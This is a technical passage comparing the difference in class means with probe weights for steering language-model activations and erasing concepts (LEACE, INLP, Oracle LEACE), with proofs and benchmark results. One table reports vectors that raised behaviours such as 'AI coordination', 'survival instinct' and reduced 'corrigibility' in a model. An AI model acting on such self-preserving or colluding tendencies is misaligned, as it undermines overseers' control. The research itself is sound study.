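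Adding $\delta$ raises the model's sentiment score, and adding $w$ lowers it because the second entry of $w$ is $-0.8$. This entry cancels noise when $w$ is used as a probe, but when $w$ is used for steering, it lowers the activation's second entry, which $m$ weights positively.

This readout is contrived, and it classifies sentiment correctly only about 57% of the time on normally distributed classes. If the model's readout were $w$, adding $w$ would raise the score by 1.64, and adding $\delta$ would raise it by only 1. In general, the most effective vector of a given length points along the readout's weights, as EleutherAI notes. But experimenters rarely know the readout. A probe trained on labels shows what can be read from the activations, but the model may use different information. When the readout is unknown, $\delta$ has a worst-case guarantee that $w$ lacks.

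The same numbers show what happens when each vector goes into an eraser. Projecting out $w$ once leaves the class means apart by

$$\delta - \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w = (1,\, 0) - \frac{1}{1.64}\,(1,\, -0.8) \approx (0.39,\; 0.49).$$

A new probe can still classify about 59% of normally distributed reviews correctly. Projecting out $\delta$, or running LEACE, makes the means equal.

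| Edit | Reads along | Writes along | Activation afterwards | Gap between class means | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out $w$ once | $w$ | $w$ | a multiple of $(0.8,\; 1)$ | $(0.39,\; 0.49)$ | 0.37 |
| Project out $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $(0,\; x_2)$ | none | 1.25 |
| LEACE | $w$ | $\delta$ | $(0.8x_2,\; x_2)$ | none | 0.61 |

For a review at $(1.5,\, 1)$, mean projection treats the whole first entry as sentiment, so it subtracts $1.5\,\delta$ and leaves $(0,\, 1)$. A second entry of 1 usually comes with a first entry of about 0.8 regardless of sentiment, so LEACE subtracts only $0.7\,\delta$ and leaves $(0.8,\, 1)$.

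### Classifier weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem well before anyone steered a language model. They record brain activity at many electrodes or points in a scan, then train a linear classifier to tell two conditions apart, such as imagining a left-hand or right-hand movement. They commonly treated the classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain the conditions differed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this can be badly misleading, using the example of a hypothetical surgeon who relies on the weights to decide where to cut.

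Their simplest case has the same form as the two-entry example with sentiment and review length. One channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, the other records only the heartbeat, and the best classifier gives them weights of 1 and $-1$. In their second case, the class means differ only in the first channel, and the second channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the label, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Noise can also give a channel a weight with the opposite sign to its true activation, which would be a concern when adding $w$ to an activation.

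Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and distinguish them from an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter extracts an estimate of the signal from the data, $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$. A pattern $a$ belongs to a model of how the data arise from the signal:

$$x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon,$$

with $x$ centred and the remainder $\varepsilon$ uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. Each filter has exactly one such pattern. To find it, take the covariance of both sides with $\hat{s}$. On the left, the covariance of $x$ with $w \cdot x$ is $\Sigma w$. On the right, the remainder drops out, so

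$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}.$$

For the linear discriminant, $\Sigma w = \Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \delta$, so its pattern is the difference in means. Since $\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})$ equals $w \cdot \delta$, the term that LEACE subtracts is $a\,\hat{s}$. LEACE therefore removes the part of the centred activation that the discriminant's score accounts for and keeps the rest.

Multiplying a trained probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a steering vector. For a least-squares probe with a two-valued label, this vector points along $\delta$. For logistic regression, or any probe trained with a penalty on its weights, the equivalence is not exact.

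The penalty matters more than one might expect. Ridge regression penalises the squared length of the weights and, with penalty strength $\lambda$, changes the discriminant to

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

which in the worked example is proportional to $(1 + \lambda,\; -0.8)$. Its effect on the readout $m$ is negative when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and positive above it. So a setting that people normally tune to prevent overfitting can decide whether the probe's weights steer forwards or backwards. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights turn towards $\delta$, and the recipe starts to overcorrect. Multiplying $\delta$ by $\Sigma$ gives $(1.25,\; 0.8)$, which no longer points along $\delta$. This may be one reason why some experiments find probe weights and differences in means nearly parallel and others don't, though activations with few correlations would produce the same agreement.

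Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction on real recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. Physically, a single small source in the brain should produce a smooth pattern of voltages across the electrodes, and they fitted such a source to five filters and to the five corresponding patterns. The fits correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56. They also often saw filters change considerably between datasets from the same person and session, while the patterns stayed relatively stable. For activations, $w$ should likewise be less stable than $\delta$, because computing $w$ involves inverting a large covariance matrix, while computing $\delta$ involves only averaging.

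Their argument is about interpreting measurements, whereas steering is an intervention. They note that the roles change when an experimenter controls brain activity, for instance with light, and observes the effect on behaviour. The experimenter then needs a model of the behaviour. A pattern shows how activations differ when the concept is present, but not how the rest of the network will respond to that difference. The worked example had to assume that response by inventing the readout $m$.

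### What INLP and R-LACE return

INLP uses each probe's weights as both read and write direction. With a least-squares probe, the case that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, its first direction is the same $w$ that LEACE reads along. Because INLP also writes along $w$, one round is rarely enough, and it returns a list of mutually perpendicular vectors. In the worked example there are two, $w_1 = (1,\, -0.8)$ and $w_2 = (0.8,\, 1)$. Adding $w_1$ lowers the score under $m$ by 0.3, and adding $w_2$ raises it by 1.4. It would be a mistake to conclude that $w_2$ is the sentiment vector. Most of that 1.4 comes from pushing up the second entry, whose average doesn't differ between positive and negative reviews at all. The difference in means is a particular mixture of the two:

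$$\delta = \frac{w_1 + 0.8\,w_2}{1.64}.$$

An orthogonal projection deletes exactly the vectors that are linear combinations of its removed directions. If INLP achieves guardedness, its projection deletes $\delta$, so $\delta$ must be one of those combinations, however many rounds INLP takes. But when there are dozens of removed directions, finding the right combination requires the class means, which are enough to compute $\delta$ without INLP.

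Probe weights also have no natural size. Their length depends on the penalty and on the units of the activations, and when a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression can keep lowering its loss by lengthening the weights without limit. The projection matrix preserves neither length nor sign, since projecting out $w$, $-w$ or $10w$ is the same operation. By contrast, the length of $\delta$ is the distance between the class means, so adding $\delta$ with a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative review to the average positive one. One could scale $w$ until adding it changed the probe's score as much as adding $\delta$ does. In the example this gives $(0.61,\, -0.49)$, and adding it still lowers the model's score, by 0.18.

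R-LACE trains a probe throughout, but it returns the projection that keeps the probe from predicting the concept, not the probe's weights. For a two-valued concept, that projection removes $\delta$, so a successful one-dimensional run recovers $\delta$ with some search error and without its sign or length.

If R-LACE removes 100 dimensions, the result is even less useful for steering. The removed subspace must contain $\delta$, but once $\delta$ is gone, the probe can do no better than a constant guess, so the choice of the other 99 dimensions doesn't affect the game's outcome.

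For labels with more than two values, $\delta$ becomes a set of vectors $\delta_j$, each the mean of class $j$ minus the mean of everything else. In a post on erasing concepts whose labels are available, EleutherAI shows that each $\delta_j$ is proportional to the covariance between the activations and that class's label. LEACE changes activations only within the space that these vectors span. Positive, neutral and negative reviews give three vectors, which lie in a plane because the three covariances add up to zero. The neutral class's own $\delta_j$ would be a sensible vector for steering towards neutral reviews. Spectral removal deletes the same plane when it removes both directions, but describes it by two perpendicular singular vectors. Each can be a blend of the class differences, so adding one may not correspond to any of the three labels.

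### Oracle LEACE

LEACE uses only the activation to determine how much of the concept to subtract. In many interpretability experiments the label is also available, which allows a smaller edit. *LEACE* derives this edit, called Oracle LEACE.

The derivation turns the usual probing problem around. A probe predicts the label from the activation, whereas Oracle LEACE predicts each entry of the activation from the label, by least squares. With class labels the best prediction is simply the class mean. Oracle LEACE subtracts this prediction and adds back the overall mean, so an activation with label $Z$ becomes $x - \mu_Z + \mu$. For two classes, $\mu_1 - \mu = (1-p)\,\delta$ and $\mu_0 - \mu = -p\,\delta$, which gives the formula in EleutherAI's post:

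$$x' = x - (Z - p)\,\delta.$$

When the classes are balanced, the edit subtracts half of $\delta$ from every positive example and adds half of $\delta$ to every negative one. This is activation steering with a coefficient that depends on the label.

It also makes clear what LEACE is doing with $w$. The LEACE dose, $w \cdot (x - \mu)/(w \cdot \delta)$, averages $1-p$ over positive examples and $-p$ over negative ones. Those are exactly the oracle's doses. Individual doses scatter around these averages because $w$ can't identify every label correctly, and the scatter makes the edit larger than it would otherwise need to be. In the worked example, where $\delta$ has length 1, the mean squared changes break down as follows:

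| Edit | Difference between classes | Scatter within classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle LEACE | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| LEACE | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Projecting out $\delta$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

All three methods move activations along $\delta$. The oracle shifts every activation in a class by the same amount so that the class means coincide, which preserves each class's shape. For example, it moves the review at $(1.5,\, 1)$ to $(1,\, 1)$ if the review is positive and to $(2,\, 1)$ if it is negative. LEACE instead projects both classes onto a line.

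Oracle LEACE's weakness is that its edit depends on the label. Two identical activations with different labels end up in different places, so the edit itself can carry information about the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and each activation is a single number, 0 or 1, that is 1 for 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Nobody can guess the label from the original activation correctly more than 60% of the time. The class means differ by $\delta = 0.2$, so Oracle LEACE moves the positive reviews to $-0.1$ and $0.9$, and the negative ones to $0.1$ and $1.1$. The means are now equal, but each value occurs in only one class, so anyone who knows the four values can identify every label.

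EleutherAI reports that in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Oracle LEACE uses the label to compute each edit, which can leave traces of the label in the edited data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the method mainly for models with frozen weights, which can't learn to exploit these traces. Ordinary LEACE avoids this problem because its edit depends only on $x$, and no function of $x$ can contain more information about the label than $x$ does.

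## Why the difference in means is preferred for steering

Anyone who steers with a fixed vector has to choose it without knowing how later layers will use the activation. EleutherAI treats this as a worst-case problem, and $\delta$ is the vector that does best under the least favourable readout that the model might plausibly have.

### The worst-case theorem

Suppose the model computes its own version of the concept as a linear score of the activation at the edited layer,

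$$\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha.$$

The experimenter doesn't know $\beta$, and the model's concept may differ somewhat from the one the experimenter labelled. The only other assumption is that the score predicts the labels better than a constant guess, so its average loss is below $L_0$. EleutherAI calls such a readout admissible. The loss must be convex and never increase when a positive example's score rises or a negative example's score falls. Cross-entropy and hinge loss both meet these conditions.

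Every admissible readout then satisfies

$$\beta \cdot \delta > 0.$$

To see why, suppose $\beta \cdot \delta \le 0$, so positive examples score no higher on average than negative ones. As in the proof about linear guardedness, replacing each example's score with its class average can't raise the average loss. If we then replace both class averages with the overall average, positive examples' scores rise or stay the same and negative examples' scores fall or stay the same, so again the loss can't rise. Every example now has the same score, and no constant guess has a loss below $L_0$, so the original readout didn't beat a constant guess.

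Conversely, if $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$, some positive multiple of $\beta$ is admissible with a suitable $\alpha$, because a small enough step along $\beta$ from zero weights lowers the loss.

Together these facts single out $\delta$. Adding a vector $u$ changes the score by $\beta \cdot u$, and for $u = \delta$ the change is positive under every admissible readout. Any other vector can be written as $u = a\,\delta + v$, with $v$ perpendicular to $\delta$. If $v$ is zero, $u$ points directly away from $\delta$ and always lowers the score. Otherwise, take the readout $\beta = \delta - t\,v$. Its inner product with $\delta$ is positive, so some positive multiple of it is admissible, but

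$$\beta \cdot u = a\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - t\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

which is negative for large enough $t$. So for every direction except that of $\delta$, some admissible readout makes the edit backfire. In the worked example of the previous section, $m$ was such a readout for the probe weights $w$.

The argument depends only on the signs of inner products between readouts and displacements. A change of units does not affect these signs, so the argument requires no particular way of measuring lengths and angles in activation space.

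### How large the effect is

The theorem determines the sign of the effect but not its size. A readout with a tiny slope can still do slightly better than a constant guess, and adding $\delta$ then barely changes its score. The worst-case effect of $\delta$ is therefore just above zero, while that of every other direction is negative.

A more useful measure compares the shift with the normal spread of the model's score. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(\beta \cdot x,\, Z) = p(1-p)\,\beta \cdot \delta$, dividing by the standard deviations gives

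$$\frac{\beta \cdot \delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\beta \cdot x)} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's score and the labels. With balanced classes the right-hand side is $2r$. Adding $\delta$ once moves a readout that correlates with the labels at 0.9 by 1.8 standard deviations, and one that correlates at 0.1 by only 0.2. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in real models: the better the two classes separate along the line through their means, the better steering works.

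The formula also shows when $\delta$ stops being the best choice. Suppose we know that $r$ is at least some value $r_0$, and we scale every candidate readout so that its scores have variance 1. We want the unit vector with the largest guaranteed effect. By the minimax theorem, it points along the shortest $\beta$ that satisfies

$$\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta \cdot \delta \ge \frac{r_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

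If $r_0$ is no higher than the correlation $\delta$ achieves as a probe, the solution points along $\delta$. Above that, the variance constraint binds and the solution points along the ridge-penalised discriminant from the previous section, $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, with $\lambda$ falling towards zero as $r_0$ approaches the best correlation any linear probe can reach. In the worked example, $\delta$ stays optimal until $r_0$ exceeds 0.45, and the best linear probe reaches 0.64. $\delta$ is therefore preferred because little is known about the readout. If there were good reason to think that the model's readout tracks the concept nearly as well as a trained probe does, a vector tilted towards the probe's weights would be better.

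### Nonlinear layers and imperfect labels

The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so the effect of a small edit depends on the gradient of the model's score at the edited activation. This gradient acts as a local $\beta$ and can differ between inputs. Even if the score separates the classes well on average, its gradient can point away from $\delta$ at some inputs. The score can also rise along $\delta$ and then fall, so the same push can raise the score of a negative review but lower that of a positive one. *WAQS* (2026) addresses this with a quadratic probe, whose gradient varies with the activation, and compares it with probe weights and differences in means, which both give fixed directions.

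The theorem still applies when the labels are imperfect, as long as the model's score predicts the labels as given better than a constant guess does. In EleutherAI's example, human misconceptions have corrupted some labels in a dataset of true and false statements, or the model relies on a concept merely correlated with truth.

But the theorem applies to every linear score that beats a constant guess on the labels, so adding $\delta$ is guaranteed to move not only the intended concept but also any other concept's score that meets this condition. For example, if positive reviews in the dataset are also longer, then adding $\delta$ raises any linear length score that predicts the labels at all.

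### Early comparisons on truthfulness

People preferred $\delta$ in practice before a theorem explained why. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with both true and false answers to each. For every attention head (a component that moves information between token positions), they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. While the model generated an answer, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes.

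Li and colleagues compared several directions for the shift and tuned the strength of each. Their score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. The unedited model scored 30.5%. Random directions raised the score to only 31.2%, probe weights to 34.8%, and the difference in means to 42.3%. Li and colleagues used the difference in means for the rest of their experiments, so their final method uses probes to choose which heads to edit and the difference in class means to set the direction of the shift.

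The comparison is confounded because the difference in means, at its best strength, also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe weights did. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move, was 0.27 for the difference in means and 0.06 for the probe weights. Pushing harder along the probe weights would not have closed the gap in the score, because Li and colleagues had already searched for the best strength. However, these results don't establish which direction improves truthfulness more for a given amount of disturbance.

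Later that year, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how language models represent true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. They proposed using $\delta$ itself as a probe, which they call mass-mean probing, and argued that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probing techniques. They also intervened on the model by adding vectors along $\delta$, which could steer it better than trained probe weights. EleutherAI wrote its proof partly to explain this result. EleutherAI also notes that $\delta$ was a robust probe when the test data differed from the training data, which the theorem doesn't explain.

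### Detection and steering on the same concepts

Truthfulness is only one concept, but Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 500 in *AXBENCH*. They tested each method both at detecting a concept and at steering towards it, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For steering, they had the edited model respond to ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response that fails on any one scores close to zero. They used half of the instructions to choose the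 steering strength for each concept and method, and the other half for evaluation.

The table lists the nine methods that they tested on both tasks, with averages over the four layers and ranks among the nine.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Rank | Steering (0–2) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 1 | 0.239 | 3 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 2 | 0.098 | 8 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 3 | 0.543 | 2 |
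| Prompting | 0.929 | 4 | 0.894 | 1 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 5 | 0.157 | 5 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 6 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Main direction of pairwise differences | 0.712 | 7 | 0.127 | 6 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 8 | 0.165 | 4 |
| Main direction of positive examples | 0.652 | 9 | 0.105 | 7 |

The probe and the difference in means are statistically indistinguishable at detection, but the difference in means scores more than twice as high at steering. The direction along which the positive examples vary most detects concepts poorly but steers slightly better than the probe. The two autoencoder rows also show that better detection doesn't guarantee better steering. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many separate features. Wu and colleagues found that choosing the feature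 that best detected a concept gave slightly worse steering than choosing one by its written description.

$\delta$ is still not a good way to control these models. Prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to put before the request, scored almost four times as high. The gap was wider in the larger model, where prompting reached about 1.07 and $\delta$ never exceeded 0.33.

Wu and colleagues' training data may have made $\delta$ less effective. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that expressed a concept, while the Gemma model they later steered wrote the texts that didn't. The difference in means therefore includes the difference between the two models' writing styles, and adding it would push Gemma towards GPT-4o-mini's style as well as towards the concept. The probe was trained on the same data, so this doesn't explain why the probe did worse.

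### Noise in the estimated difference

The theorem is about the true class means, and an experimenter has only estimates. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for example, computes both probe weights and differences in means from 50 positive and 50 negative texts. With $n$ independent examples in each class and the same covariance $S$ within both, the expected squared length of the error in the estimated $\delta$ is

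$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the variances of all the entries. Activations have thousands of entries, so the error can be long even if each entry's mean is fairly accurate. A readout nearly perpendicular to the true $\delta$ can then have a negative inner product with the estimate, and the guarantee fails for it. The discriminant is in a worse position: with fewer examples than dimensions, it can't even be computed without a penalty.

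Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to remove this kind of noise. They passed the training activations of Llama-3.1-8B through a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features and kept only the features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They then rebuilt the activations from those features and computed the probe weights and $\delta$ as usual. They measured the percentage-point increase in the share of responses that showed the desired behaviour.

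| Concept | Probe | Probe, denoised | $\delta$ | $\delta$, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 24 | 12 | 38 | 46 |
| Refusal | 32 | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 18 | 16 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Myopic reward | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The denoised columns are for 1,000 retained features. Denoising improved $\delta$ on five of the six concepts and worsened the probe on five. Before denoising, $\delta$ beat the probe on three concepts, tied on two and lost on one, and its lead was sizeable only on AI coordination. There were only 50 test prompts for each concept, though, so one response changes a score by 2 points and most of these differences amount to a few responses. The results also vary with the number of retained features.

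In a further test, Zhao and colleagues gradually added the discarded features back in amplified form. Steering generally got worse, which supports their view that these features were noise.

### Comparisons at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, addressed the confound in the truthfulness experiment. They measured how much each edit changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences, and compared the steering effects of different vectors at the same level of disturbance. They also tested the whole range of ridge-penalised vectors between the discriminant (small $\lambda$) and $\delta$ (large $\lambda$). These are the vectors with the best guaranteed effect when the readout is known to be accurate.

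The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at $\delta$ itself. Steering was best when $\lambda$ was between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives vectors much nearer to $\delta$. When the comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model, the best steering vector was at least as close to $\delta$ as the best probe in 59 of 60 cases.

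How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of $\delta$, and no vector in the range clearly beat $\delta$. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as $\delta$, and an intermediate vector did 27–56% better than $\delta$ on held-out reviews. When Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. They attribute most of it to the mismatch between the original texts.

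The two kinds of vector also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's. A steering vector is a displacement, so they could apply this map to it directly, while a probe required the transpose of the reverse map. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance detection performance. Transferred differences in means had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own, and retained less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by their preset criteria, and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss.

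None of the vectors in these experiments were derived from an eraser, but the results for $\delta$ also apply to LEACE's write direction. The results near the discriminant end of the range show that LEACE's read direction is a poor choice for steering, as is INLP's first direction with a least-squares probe. Those results do not apply to INLP's later directions.

### Cases where another vector steers better

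A probe can steer better than $\delta$ on one concept without contradicting the theorem, which only rules out a reversed effect. The model's readout may just happen to lie close to the probe's weights. Showing that $\delta$ is the wrong default would require probes to steer better across many concepts and models, with both vectors computed from the same activations, each applied at its best strength, and with equal side effects. Such a result would suggest that real readouts are usually accurate and that planning for the worst case is too cautious.

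Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, report the clearest result in favour of probes. They gave a model a Python program, asked it to restate the program, and steered it towards writing JavaScript instead. GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 5. They used linear regression, logistic regression and a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear predictor from which they extracted the direction that most influenced its predictions.

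| Vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 4.34 | 4.56 |
| Logistic regression | 3.83 | 4.53 |
| Linear regression | 1.22 | 4.56 |
| Difference in means | 2.61 | 1.38 |

On Gemma, every trained predictor gave good translations and $\delta$ gave almost none. Beaglehole and colleagues checked 15 of the top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran and passed at least five test cases, so the ratings seem sound. However, linear regression was excellent on Gemma and useless on Llama, an inconsistency one would expect from a vector that depends on a favourable readout. All the methods did about equally well at steering between human languages.

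Seemingly minor choices can affect the results of these comparisons more than the formula for the vector does. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used recursive feature machines to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage. They varied only which of the last four tokens of the prompt supplied the activations, and the share of concepts that they could steer successfully ranged from 26.6% to 61.3%. For fears alone, it ranged from 9.3% to 74.5%. They saw a similar dependence with other methods, including the difference in means. The result of a comparison at a single token position may therefore depend more on the position than on the vectors.

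Davarmanesh and colleagues also found that yes-or-no labels were too crude. An instruction to act afraid of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but both prompts usually get the same positive label. The researchers replaced these labels with a measure of the attention from the chosen token to the instruction. This change, combined with choosing the token position separately at each layer, raised the success rate above 90%.

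A vector can also steer better than $\delta$ if its training uses the rest of the model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes such directly optimised directions alongside probe weights and mean differences. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, ReFT-r1 learns a single unit vector for both detection and steering. During training, it measures how strongly a text expresses the concept along the vector, adds the vector to the activations in proportion, and adjusts the vector to make the model more likely to produce the example responses. The gradients pass through the later layers, so they carry information about the readout that class means lack. ReFT-r1 detected concepts as well as $\delta$ and scored 0.543 at steering, against 0.239 for $\delta$.

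But training through the model does not guarantee success. The supervised steering vector in the same benchmark was also trained to make the example responses more likely, though without the detection part or the fixed length, and it had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026.

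## Removing a component compared with adding a vector

LEACE and steering with $\delta$ both move activations along $\delta$, but they change different statistics of the activations. Adding a vector changes the mean without affecting the covariance with the label. LEACE removes that covariance and preserves the mean, so it is not equivalent to steering with an automatic strength control.

### Constant and varying parts of an edit

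*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists vector addition, nullspace projection, soft projection and affine maps as separate ways to steer. All of them have the affine form $r(x) = Ax + b$, so one calculation covers them all. Splitting the activation into its mean and its deviation from the mean gives

$$r(x) - x = \underbrace{(A - I)\,\mu + b}_{\text{constant part}} \;+\; \underbrace{(A - I)(x - \mu)}_{\text{varying part}}.$$

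The constant part moves every activation by the same vector, so it is a steering vector, even if unintended. The varying part depends on the activation and averages to zero over the data. After the edit, the overall mean is $\mu$ plus the constant part, and the gap between the class means is $A\delta$, which doesn't depend on $b$.

Adding a vector $v$ means setting $A = I$ and $b = v$. The constant part is $v$ and the varying part is zero. Both class means move by $v$, so the gap between them is still $\delta$ and the covariance with the label is still $p(1-p)\,\delta$. Steering therefore erases nothing, however large $v$ is. If a probe has weights $w$ and constant $c$, changing the constant to $c - w \cdot v$ gives every edited activation its original score.

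A probe trained before the edit behaves differently. Adding a large enough vector in the positive direction makes it classify every review as positive, so its accuracy on balanced data falls to 50%, as it would after erasure. One therefore has to train a new probe to find out whether the information is gone. Like the old probe, the later layers of a language model are not retrained after the edit, so adding a constant vector can change what the model writes even though it removes no information.

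LEACE chooses $b$ so that the constant part is zero, and both class means end up at $\mu$. Every linear score keeps its average over the whole dataset. It now has that same average within each class, which *LEACE* calls statistical parity, so in this sense erasure favours neither value of the concept.

The proof that this $b$ is the best choice also puts a price on steering. Because the varying part averages to zero, the mean squared change is the sum of two separate terms:

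$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 = \lVert \text{constant part} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (A - I)(x - \mu) \rVert^2.$$

Adding a vector $c$ to LEACE's output increases the mean squared change by exactly $\lVert c \rVert^2$ and does not affect linear guardedness. One can therefore combine erasure with steering and choose the amount of each separately.

Erasing a concept so that the representation expresses "neither value on average" can still change how often a behaviour occurs, because behaviour isn't a linear score. Suppose a later layer gives positive reviews a score of $+1$ and negative reviews a score of $-1$, and the model writes praise for a film whenever the score exceeds 0.1. If the classes are balanced, the model praises half the films. After erasure every score is 0, so the average is unchanged, but the model praises none of them. In the same way, erasing toxicity could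 make a model produce toxic text more often, as Singh warns, if the average score were on the toxic side of the threshold.

### Doses that depend on the input

Suppose three reviews lie at $-2$, $0$ and $1$ on a sentiment axis where the average review is at $0$. Adding $1.5$ to each moves them to $-0.5$, $1.5$ and $2.5$, which preserves their order and spacing. Erasure moves all three to $0$, so the harshest review rises by $2$, the favourable one falls by $1$, and the middle one stays where it was.

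Removing a component is convenient for fairness because the correction depends on the strength of the signal. Removal leaves a biography with no gender signal unchanged and makes a large correction to one with a strong signal, without anyone having to label either. Adding a fixed vector would shift the neutral biography as much as the others. Removal is the wrong method for making a model more cheerful, though, because it makes already cheerful reviews less cheerful.

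Erasure also can't go any further once it is complete. LEACE's matrix is a projection, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, whereas adding a vector twice doubles its effect. One can scale the varying part by a strength $s$, which gives

$$x' = x - s\,\frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\;\delta.$$

The class gap becomes $(1 - s)\,\delta$. Setting $s = 1$ removes the concept, and $s = 0.5$ leaves half the gap. Negative values of $s$ widen the gap, which makes positive reviews more positive and negative reviews more negative. The overall mean stays at $\mu$ for every $s$, so no setting makes every review more positive. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) makes the similar point that amplifying a direction scales a component the activation already has, so it can't induce a feature that was absent.

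The place where removal stops is only a midpoint when the classes are balanced. In general

$$\mu = p\,\mu_1 + (1 - p)\,\mu_0,$$

so if one review in ten is positive, erased activations centre on a point one tenth of the way from the negative mean to the positive mean. Refitting LEACE on a sample with a different share of positive reviews leaves the read and write directions as they were, because they depend only on the class means and the covariance within classes. But it slides the endpoint along $\delta$. Both erasers achieve guardedness on their own data, and an experimenter who treats the erased state as "neutral" has let the make-up of the dataset decide what neutral means.

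### One-sided concepts

A point between positive and negative reviews resembles a lukewarm review. Gender has a similar middle in English, where a writer can use "they". "Written in French" has no such middle, because no text is written in a language halfway between French and everything else. Texts without this property are in English, Polish, Python and so on, so $\mu_0$ is an average over all of them, and $\mu$ lies somewhere between that average and French.

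After erasure, a linear probe can no longer distinguish French from other text at the edited layer, but the edit doesn't specify which language the model should produce. That depends on what else remains in the activation and on the other token positions, which may well contain French text. An experimenter who wants English can add the English mean minus the French mean, which requires labels for both languages.

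Steering works well in only one direction for one-sided concepts, such as whether text is in French. Adding $\delta$ pushes text towards French, but subtracting it pushes text towards a blend of whatever the negative examples contain. If they are mostly English, $-\delta$ is close to a French-to-English vector, but not if half of them are computer code. Subtracting $\delta$ still has an advantage over erasure, because it can move text as far from French as one likes.

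Adding $-p\,\delta$ after LEACE moves the endpoint from $\mu$ to $\mu_0$. This fix makes sense when the negative examples resemble one another, because $\mu_0$ is then a typical activation without the concept, but it helps little for French.

Ravfogel and colleagues' edited face photographs may show the same problem. "Wearing glasses" is one-sided, and a picture halfway between glasses and no glasses has a faint dark band across the eyes. An edit that gives every face that band would look much like the sunglasses the researchers saw in their edited photographs.

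*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues steered the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 171 emotion vectors, which it calls unipolar. Adding a vector for "afraid" is meant to make the model sound afraid, but erasing "afraid" doesn't determine whether it should sound calm, angry or bored.

### The role of the origin

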